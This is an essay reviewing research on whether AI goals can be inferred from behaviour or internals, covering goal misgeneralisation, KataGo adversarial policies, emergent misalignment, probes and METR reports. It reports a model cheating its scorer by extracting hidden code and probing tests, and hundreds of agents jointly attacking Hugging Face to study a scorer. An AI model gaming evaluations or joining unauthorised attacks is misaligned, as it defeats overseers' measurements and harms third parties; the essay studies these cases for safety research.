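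They then consider an AI that has learned a substitute for the intended goal, much like the lamp-seeker. It pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 percent of the time when that measure says a patient is healthy. With the second drug, the AI might believe that B is up to 64 points worse than A, instead of 40. If we know nothing about how its notion relates to the official measure, the limit is 100 points and the record is useless. Knowing that the substitute is close to the intended goal therefore helps, but in this case it isn't enough to predict a single choice.

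These are worst-case limits too, since they allow the uncertain patients to respond in any way. Doctors usually know something about how a drug works, and Bellot and colleagues show that this knowledge can narrow the range. They also assume that the AI always takes the action it believes is best, which makes it easier to predict than a system that sometimes doesn't.

### What "conceptual space" could mean

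The distances above compare goals by the policies or predictions they imply, not by how similar the goals seem to people. Wanting cheddar seems similar to wanting brie, but wanting cheese seems different from wanting a lamp, no matter how often the lamp is next to the cheese.

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is one precise way to describe such judgements, though Rajcic and Søgaard don't mention it and may have meant something looser. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Gärdenfors represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size and sweetness. The closer two points are, the more similar the things seem. A natural concept is a convex region, so if two points both count as cheese, every point between them does too. We could extend this to goals by placing each goal at the point that represents what it aims at.

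On this reading, the lamp-seeker is nearly optimal for finding cheese, but its goal is still far from cheese, because lamps and cheese differ in taste, smell and almost everything else we care about in food. The clumsy mouse fails twenty times as often, but its goal is at distance zero from the intended one. The distance between two goals also depends on which qualities we weigh most. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A yellow lamp is very close to cheese if what matters is colour, but not if what matters is whether it is food.

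This makes "almost arbitrarily far" hard to take literally. Distance is undefined until someone chooses a set of dimensions and weights, and many of the obvious scales have a maximum. A more careful claim is that a small change in parameters, or a tiny loss of performance, can accompany a change of goal that people would consider large.

A formal goal may also fail to match the words we use for it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether wanting cheese and olives, but not cheese on its own, is an instance of wanting cheese. A utility function can describe this preference exactly by assigning +1 to cheese with olives and −1 to cheese alone. If a mouse can always choose between the two and acts perfectly on this preference, it gets the maximum MEG score for that function. Whether the mouse wants cheese depends on what we mean by "wants cheese", so further measurement of the mouse won't answer the question.

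Fairness is a more serious case. Under one definition that Bellot and colleagues use, an AI considers its decision fair if it believes the person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. If 60 percent of a group do well under some decision, the AI may believe their success rate would have been anything from 0 to 100 percent had they belonged to the other group. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI's behaviour can never narrow this range. So even an AI that gets excellent results by every recorded measure may not be trying to be fair in the sense its designers intended.

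### How much the argument proves

The claim about parameter space does not work as an objection to the behavioural accounts, because neither MEG nor Orseau and colleagues' method uses a system's parameters. Two networks with very different parameters but the same policy get the same score, and if a tiny change in the parameters alters the policy, the score is based on the altered policy. The gap between parameters and behaviour is a problem for someone who reasons from the parameters, for example by assuming that a model has kept its goal because further training changed its weights only slightly.

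The lamp-seeker shows that the gap between behaviour and goals affects these accounts, but most of the evidence for the gap concerns what can happen. The lamp has to be near the cheese, the quirk has to fall on the recorded choice, and the uncertain patients have to respond in an unlucky way. To show that a near-optimal system is probably far from the intended goal, we would need to know how often training produces lamp-seekers and how often it produces clumsy mice, and we can't learn those frequencies from a worst-case theorem.

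Near-optimal behaviour also limits how often a system can fail in some new settings, whatever its goal. The lamp-seeker misses the cheese in 1 percent of trials. If it keeps the same policy in a new setting where no arrangement of lamp and cheese is more than five times as frequent as before, it will miss the cheese in at most 5 percent of trials. More generally, if a system faces one decision at a time and keeps the same policy, and no situation becomes more than *k* times as frequent, its failures become at most *k* times as frequent.

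For many purposes this guarantee is all the designers need, and they don't have to settle what the system really wants. The guarantee becomes weak when a rare situation becomes common, as when someone moves the lamp to the other end for good. It also counts all failures alike, so it can hold even if the 1 percent includes a catastrophe. And it gives no limit for situations that have never come up before, because no value of *k* covers them.

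## Near-optimal behaviour and apparent goals in trained systems

Some real networks behave like the lamp-seeking mouse. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play simple video games, then changed one feature of each game to find out what the networks had learned to pursue. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system still acts capably in new conditions but pursues something other than the goal its designers trained it for. If the system gets stuck or dies instead, they call this a failure of capability.

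### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the network became good at getting there. When they moved the coin to random places, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

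In the training levels, going right also gets the coin, so an observer could not have told from any record of those levels which of the two the network was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues then trained more networks with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels was enough to make a network much more likely to go for the coin, even though ignoring the coin would have lost it at most 2 percent of its reward during training. Near-optimal behaviour for the intended goal was therefore less misleading here than perfect behaviour, because training could act on the small difference in reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels. The resulting agent could handle coins anywhere in a level.

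In a less encouraging experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner during training. The larger the region, the better the mouse did with cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was already an imperfect guide with smaller regions. A small difference between the two goals during training was therefore enough to correct the network in one game but not in another.

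In a second maze, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it was then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 percent of the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the line. Nothing in the training distinguished "yellow things" from "lines", so whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape. The problem of choosing the dimensions of conceptual space therefore arises in a real network.

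A network can learn a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In a game with keys and chests, only opening chests earns points, and each chest uses up a key. When there are twice as many chests as keys, a player does well by collecting every key. Langosco and colleagues trained a network under those conditions, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

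### Which goal did the network have?

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun network might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To check, they made the wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the goal "move right" over "get to the wall".

The training method also has a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The first component, however, behaved as if the goal was to go right, so the system may not have a single goal.

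It is also unclear whether "move right" is a goal. A rule such as "go right unless something is in the way" might predict the network's behaviour just as well, and Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing agent and device descriptions is meant to settle such questions. Langosco and colleagues base their definition of goal misgeneralisation on that method, but they applied it only to paths they had generated on a small grid. For a path that leads capably to the goal's old position, the agent description was about eight million times as probable as the device description. For a path that gets stuck after the starting position changes, the agent description had a probability of only 0.07. The method therefore separates the two kinds of failure on the grid, but Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and nobody has run it on CoinRun.

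The coin did have some effect on the network's behaviour. Even when the coin had always been at the end in training, the network missed the moved coin less often than a player unable to see it would have. Some of this may be luck, since a network that stays alive longer has more chances to run into the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study named after the game, a network trained on 100,000 levels outperformed the comparison by 3.63 percent, plausibly because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. As a possible fix, the study also tests an agent that keeps learning in levels where the coin has moved, without any information about reward there, and reports that this agent generalised to the correct goal. But the agent needs experience of the new levels first, so an observer can't use the method to predict what an ordinary network will do when it first encounters one.

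These games support the claim that a system can behave well by the intended standard while appearing to have a goal that people would consider quite different. They don't support the part about parameter space, because the experiments didn't compare the network's parameters with those of a true coin-seeker.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it otherwise plays so poorly that human amateurs can beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Kellin Pelrine,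 a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

KataGo's design provides some evidence about whether it has a goal other than winning or a false belief about the board. The program estimates its chance of winning and searches for moves that keep this estimate high. In the games it loses this way, the estimate tends to stay high until it is too late to save the ring. A program with a different goal might recognise the danger and ignore it, but KataGo's estimate doesn't reflect the danger. The hypothesis that KataGo wants to win but wrongly believes the ring is safe therefore explains both its ordinary games and these losses.

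A critic could reply that KataGo's real goal is a high estimate of its chance of winning, which merely coincides with winning in ordinary positions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the moves alone can't refute this. But the false belief is the more useful explanation, because it also lets an observer predict that KataGo will make mistakes in positions with rings and not in the rest of the game.

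Attempts to fix this weakness have had limited success. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made positions of this kind, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version, mostly with new variants of the same ring. The programs apparently learned about particular rings without learning how to tell in general whether a ring is safe.

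The Go programs don't support the conceptual-distance argument. A program that loses a won game to a weak opponent is playing about as far from optimally as it can, yet we have no good reason to say that its goal has changed. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of capability. Such losses show that excellent play in millions of ordinary games gives little protection against an opponent who can choose the position.

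### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

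In one control experiment, the training data contained similar insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that the effect of training on insecure code depended on the purpose the request implied.

Later researchers produced the effect with much smaller changes. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues left a 14-billion-parameter model's original parameters unchanged and added an adjustment to one layer, with about 19,000 trainable parameters. Training this adjustment on narrowly harmful advice made the model broadly misaligned. The effect is also easy to reverse. A team at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour.

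A change to only a few numbers can still be a large step in parameter space. The 19,000 numbers combine to shift about 71 million connection strengths in that layer, and there is no fixed limit on the size of the shift. To show that the step was short, researchers would have to compare its length with that of a harmless change, such as ordinary training on safe code.

These experiments test the gap between parameters and behaviour. They don't test departure from an optimum, because GPT-4o was not following the optimal strategy for being a good assistant, and nobody knows what that strategy would be. They are also weak evidence about the altered model's goal. The model answered acceptably in about four cases out of five, so the hypothesis that it wants to harm people predicts most of its answers wrongly, although the hypothesis does better than it did before the training.

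### Satisfying the scorer

Language models increasingly work as agents that write and run code on long tasks, and an automatic scorer usually grades the result. The designers want the agent to do the task, but the scorer checks only some signs that it has. The best strategy for passing may therefore be to find out which signs it checks.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model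 extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
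| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The last is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest and highest estimates come from the same runs, and differ by a factor of about 24 only because the evaluator changed the goal used for scoring from "solve the task as intended" to "get the task marked as solved".

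This case supports part of the conceptual-distance argument. If we judged the model only by its marks, we would think it was an excellent problem-solver, even though it got some of those marks by reading the answers. But its behaviour isn't near-optimal for the *intended* goal, because under that goal the cheating attempts are failures. METR could identify those attempts because it examined how the model got its results. The case therefore shows that a high score is poor evidence of the intended goal, which is a weaker claim than saying that near-optimal behaviour is poor evidence of it. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the preference for high marks may not be a goal that stays fixed across tasks.

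METR is more confident that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI reported such incidents. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, better observed behaviour could be evidence that a model aims to behave well or that it aims to hide its misbehaviour, and an outside tester doesn't have the evidence about training and monitoring needed to tell which.

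### Attributing a motive after the July incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Many of them had tasks that, by mistake, could not be solved in the permitted way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions.

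The main evidence is what the agents wrote while reasoning. METR used AI agents to analyse and tag the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each transcript could have several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
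| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags barely separate the two main motives, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both. An AI analyst also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was learning about the scorer for about 60 percent and getting solutions or earlier records for about 30 percent. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts for reasons other than copying a solution. In a short summary with the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says only that learning how the scorer works was the most common reason, which is a safer claim than one about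 what mattered most to each agent.

The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. METR found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that the analysts were deceptive.

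The agents' circumstances provide further evidence. Many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so a stolen one would have been of little use. The group had also worked out how to produce the answers that the benchmark expected, but did not submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. An agent with that belief and the goal of passing has good reason to study the scorer. This reasoning from the intentional stance supports the same motive as the tags do, without relying on the AI analysts' judgement of which motive was primary.

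The belief was false, as OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The optimal strategy for passing was to submit the answers they had and stop, which would have earned the agents perfect scores. Instead, they spent days on elaborate research into the scorer. An observer who compared their behaviour with the optimal strategy would have concluded that they didn't want to pass. As with KataGo, we can identify the goal only if we allow for a mistaken belief, which the observer learns of here from the agents' written reasoning.

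Even with that belief, "each agent wants to pass its own task" does not explain some of the behaviour. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to run such an experiment, but agreed after other agents urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were probably already close to zero. These agents may have valued the group's success, or they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour, but the investigation did not cover this question.

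The obvious way to decide between such explanations is to rerun the agents under changed conditions, for example with tasks they can solve or with a clear statement that nobody will read the transcripts. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

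In the incident, the agents' apparent goals differed widely from the intended ones, and near-optimal behaviour did not hide the gap. The agents were open in their reasoning about breaking their instructions. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope, and at least one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Those that went ahead understood well enough what the designers wanted, so the gap did not come from misunderstanding the goal.

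### Predictions about new situations

An instrumentalist may say that all this counts against particular goal attributions, not the method, since we can always revise the goal after a surprise. Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, thinks this is not good enough for AI safety. He argues this in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), which recommends asking how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour instead of whether the system *is* an agent.

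According to Shah, the case for AI risk has to establish that a system will do something it has never done before, with catastrophic results. The usual explanation is that the system is pursuing the wrong goal. But if "pursuing a goal" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, then saying that it has a goal just repeats that those predictions have worked so far. We have checked them in situations that did not involve a catastrophe, and their success there does not by itself show that they will hold in one that does. Shah concludes that the argument needs some other support, such as details of how the system works, extrapolation from trends, or knowledge of which solutions its training method tends to favour.

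His argument applies equally to reassuring predictions. Someone who had watched the CoinRun network in thousands of levels might have said that it wanted the coin and would follow it anywhere. The coin never moved in training, though the levels differed in almost every other respect, so watching more of them would not have helped. Someone who knew that the coin's position was fixed would have had reason to doubt the prediction before anyone ran the test.

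The July incident is a harder case for either side. METR had published its findings in June on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, so "it will try to satisfy the scorer" was an available hypothesis, and it turned out to describe much of what the agents did in a very different situation. But it gave no reason to expect that hundreds of them would cooperate, or that some would give up their own chances to help the rest. Most of them were also instances of a different model. The goal explains what the agents were trying to do, but not how far they would go to do it.

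In reply to Shah, jbkjr suggests holding the intentional stance to a higher standard, under which a good attribution should predict behaviour in new kinds of situation as well as familiar ones. This would require a model close to the processes that produce the behaviour, and therefore further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. These assumptions would explain why the predictions carry over to new situations, while the intentional stance would still define what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed with all of this. Both therefore keep Dennett's account of what it means to have a goal, but they want evidence about the system's internal workings before trusting a goal attribution in an untested situation.

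## Looking for the goal inside the system

Two systems can behave identically in every situation anyone has observed and still act differently in a new one. Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) illustrates this with two tic-tac-toe players. The first finds the best move in each position by searching the possible continuations. The second looks up the same move in a table. Any measure based on their games therefore gives them the same score.

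If the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the first player searches again under the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the second follows its old table and loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah's intuition is that the first player is trying to win and the second is not. Saying that the second player's goal is to follow its table would only restate its policy.

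In the discussion below the essay, Shah agrees with a reader that some goal must have determined the moves in the table. But that goal may belong to whoever filled in the table rather than to the player, much as Kenton and colleagues found an agent when they considered a thermostat together with its designers. Finding a search inside a system doesn't show that the system has a goal either. Shah mentions a system that searches its possible actions for one that starts with the letter "A", and few people would call that pursuing a goal.

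### Behaviour or structure

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, by which he meant what a system would do in every possible situation. On this definition the two players differ, because they would act differently under the reversed rules. But two systems that would act alike in every situation are equally goal-directed, even if one is just an enormous lookup table. He reasoned that researchers want to know whether goal-directed systems are safe and competitive, and that both depend only on what a system does. He granted that we usually have only a system's source code or structure to go on. He thought we should use it to work out how goal-directed a system is, but not to define the term.

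Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied with an analogy to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around, but one of two equally angry people may be safer, for instance because they are tired and go to bed. If we defined anger by behaviour, we would also miss that angry people often fantasise about punching someone, and that people can pretend to be angry. Shimi conceded that his argument from safety probably fails, but he still held that if real and pretended anger led to the same actions in every situation, the difference would not matter to someone who only wanted to predict whether the person would throw a punch.

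Ngo doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behave the same way in every situation but think differently, except by using an infinite lookup table. He saw no reason to shape an everyday concept around such a remote case. He used AlphaGo as his example instead. The full program searches through many possible games, but its value network, which evaluates positions, also plays very well without any search. It would be hard to tell the two apart by their moves, but someone who knew which one was playing could better predict its moves in positions nobody had seen it play.

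By the end, the two agreed that in practice researchers have to look inside the system, and differed mainly over how much they can learn from behaviour alone. In a later exchange, a reader pointed out to Shimi that a goal-directed system could behave in any way for a while to deceive. Shimi replied that it must eventually pursue its goal to achieve it. This defends the definition, since behaviour in every situation includes the moment when the pretence ends, but it doesn't help an observer who wants a warning before then.

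*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) avoids the dispute by defining two kinds of goal-directedness. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if a goal helps predict its actions, and mechanistically goal-directed if a goal helps predict its internal structure. In the second case, we can separate the system into a representation of the goal and a process that optimises for it. Similarly, calling someone honest can mean that they tend to tell the truth or that they value it. The essay conjectures that the two kinds of goal-directedness occur together when goals are complicated and environments diverse, because rules of thumb would not be enough. If so, capable behaviour in varied conditions would be evidence of an internal goal. But the essay leaves open how much optimisation can be stored in rules of thumb, so we can't say how varied the conditions have to be.

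### Recognising policies that optimise something

Ngo later mentored a project that tried to recognise goal-directedness by training classifiers. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera call a policy goal-directed if it looks like the product of optimising some goal, without asking which one. They generate policies in three ways:

- They pick a policy at random.
- They give every state or transition a random reward and take a near-optimal policy for those rewards.
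- They give rewards to only a few states or transitions and take a near-optimal policy for those. These rewards are called *sparse*, and a system may need to plan far ahead to reach them.

A policy's score is its probability under the method with random rewards divided by its probability under random choice. Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms and can stay or switch at each step. It has four possible policies, because it can do either in each room. If each room gets a random reward, the best policy is to stay in the better room and leave the worse one. Each room is equally likely to be the better one, so the policy of settling in the first room has probability ½ under random rewards. It has probability ¼ under random choice, so its score is 2. Always switching and always staying score 0 because neither is ever the best policy.

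In larger environments, it is impossible to check every possible reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then by Bayes' rule the score is *p*/(1 − *p*). For the settled mouse, a perfect classifier would output 2/3, which again gives a score of 2.

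They first tried this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature for recognising an optimised policy was how seldom it stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from the ones it visited. With these features the classifiers could separate optimised policies from random ones, but not sparse rewards from dense ones. A more elaborate classifier did separate sparse from dense rewards in a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger.

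The classifiers failed other checks on the taxi game. When Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same. They also swapped actions in pairs throughout the policies, which in this game turns north into south and east into west, and the ratings still didn't change. They took this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often the taxi stays where it is.

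To test a language model, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. They graded some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of the text, to stand in for dense rewards, and others on one or ten random tokens, to stand in for sparse rewards. They trained a classifier to tell these copies apart by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, then tested it on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. The classifier correctly ranked the copies graded on one token as the sparsest, followed by those graded on ten tokens and then all tokens. It also classified a model trained on people's preferences between answers, which receives only one update per text, as sparse with about 66 percent accuracy.

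The classifier had therefore learned something that carried over to new data, but it is doubtful that this was goal-directedness. A taxi with sparse rewards has to drive a long way before it gets any reward. A language model graded on one random token is rewarded for that token alone, so it doesn't need to plan further ahead. Because the token is random, the sparse grade equals the dense grade on average, so both versions of the training have the same optimal strategy, which is to predict every token as well as possible. The sparse version mainly differs in giving a noisier signal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have learned quirks of the training process, and that without an agreed standard of goal-directedness they can't check what it measures.

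They say their definition fits the intentional stance and makes no claim about a system's internal structure, while Rajcic and Søgaard class their work as mechanistic. Both descriptions are partly right. The definition is about policies, and in the small environments the classifiers' only inputs were the policies and the environments. In the Llama-2 test, the inputs were activations. An instrumentalist can use activations to estimate whether a system has a goal without contradicting instrumentalism.

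### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard think mechanistic approaches avoid some problems of behavioural ones. Researchers don't have to define goals exactly if they can collect examples of goal-directed systems and train a *probe*, a small model that takes a larger model's internal states as input, to detect what the examples have in common. But Rajcic and Søgaard raise two further objections.

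One objection is *multiple realisability*. Systems that pursue the same goal may use very different mechanisms, and even a single system may contain several. For example, a probe that had learned to recognise searches would miss the tic-tac-toe player that uses a table. The objection is strong against a universal detector of goal-directedness, but weaker against a probe for one model. Its strength also depends on the level of description. Ngo wanted to describe AlphaGo as "searching through possible games", and two programs with entirely different code can both fit that description.

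The other objection is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A therapist may tell a client that she is really looking for recognition, or an astronomer may tell an astronaut that the Evening Star she is heading for is Venus. In an earlier example, a mouse learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If goals are like this, no inspection of the mouse's brain will reveal that its goal is cheese.

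But examining the mouse's brain is a good way to predict what it will do next. Suppose someone puts a lemon in the maze. An observer who knows only that the mouse has always found cheese would expect it to ignore the lemon, while one who had found the goal "something yellow" in its brain would expect it to go for the lemon. A probe can't show which yellow things the mouse will come across, though. The prediction needs facts about both the brain and the maze, so the example counts against relying on probes alone.

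### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a probe could identify a network's goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting random points into two classes and were easy enough that training was sure to succeed. They then trained classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance once there were enough networks for a fair test. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a different classifier might have succeeded, but they suspect the classifiers failed because goals are not directly encoded in the weights and can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals can't be told apart.

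There may be a simpler explanation if the networks had a hidden layer. For example, a network with a single hidden unit multiplies its input *x* by one weight and then by another.

| First weight | Second weight | Output | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6*x* | A |
| −2 | −3 | 6*x* | A |
| 2 | −3 | −6*x* | B |
| −2 | 3 | −6*x* | B |

Neither weight alone gives any information about the task, and no straight line separates the A pairs from the B pairs. But the product of the two weights identifies the task. A classifier therefore has all the information it needs, but it has to learn how to combine the weights. With more hidden units, there are more products to find and more ways to order the units, so a classifier trained on at most 1,000 examples could easily fail. An observer could also identify the task by running each network on points from both tasks and checking which task's points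 it sorts correctly.

The test therefore provides little evidence about probes of activations in a large model. Researchers usually train such a probe on a single model, where each unit keeps its role from one example to the next. Even the copies in the Llama-2 test had a common starting point, so their units probably matched up, whereas the units of separately trained networks have no common order. Sorting points is also a doubtful example of a goal, since these networks don't act on an environment. The result is still evidence against being able to read the goals of unrelated models directly from their weights.

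### A language model's map and plans

Arghal and colleagues also probed their language model, GPT-OSS-20B, while it navigated the grids. OpenAI released this small model in 2025. It received a text map of the whole grid and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from open floors to mazes with only one route. The model ran ten times on each of ten grids for every combination of size and wall density.

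The share of optimal steps fell from 97.3 percent in the smallest grids to 78.7 percent in the largest, and from 100 percent on open floors to 66.6 percent in mazes. A high share is easier to reach on open floors because two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so even random steps would often be optimal. Turning or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model had not just learned to favour a direction, as the CoinRun network seems to have done.

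In a further set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Fewer than 3 percent of moves were non-optimal, though, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4 against 75.5 percent).

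Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it has learned about games from its training text. The instructions may have contributed, since they explain what keys do and stress that a door can't be opened without one. The model's moves are consistent with either a mistake about the shortest path or a weak second goal of collecting keys. If it were a mistake, clearly telling the model that the key is useless should stop it from being drawn to the key.

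To find out what the model had represented, they trained probes on its activations just before and just after it reasoned about a step. Each probe took the coordinates of a square and classified it as open floor, a wall, the goal or the model's own position. Before reasoning, a non-linear probe classified about 70 percent of squares correctly. In 11 by 11 grids, it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The non-linear probe identified the goal square in 83 to 99 percent of cases, but often labelled nearby squares as the goal too. When limited to one goal square, its prediction was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. Walls were less clear in the map decoded by the probe. The map's accuracy dropped from 75 percent before reasoning to 60 percent after it.

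They then compared each move with the best move on the decoded map. If a move is wrong on the real map but right on the decoded one, the model could be pursuing its goal with a false belief about the map.

| Size of grid | Moves optimal on the real map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Real mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
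| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 percent of the mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of failures comes from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Judging the system against the decoded map would allow for false beliefs as well as limited ability.

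The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In every row, the real map predicts the moves at least slightly better than the decoded map, so the model seems to have more information about the grid than the probe recovers. It can still access the map in its instructions while it reasons, so it doesn't need to keep a full copy where the probe was reading. Some of the errors in the decoded map therefore probably come from the probe. Many mistakes would also fit a wrong map by chance. The reverse comparison, in an appendix, supports this. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 percent were right on the real one in the smallest grids, and 61.1 percent in the largest.

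Arghal and colleagues found that the decoded maps accounted for the model's moves better than the real map did when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the model and the goal. They read this as a sign that the model acts on an uncertain map. But allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as optimal, so part of the improvement is automatic.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent after. Longer sequences were easier to recover before reasoning, but even then the probe got the first five moves all right only 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 percent of the time, though a fairer baseline would take into account that paths often continue in a straight line. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations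 from the wider map and route towards the next move.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers prepared pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change the move when the activations were those for the grid itself or for the token just before the answer. This second result is less informative, because replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it the other grid.

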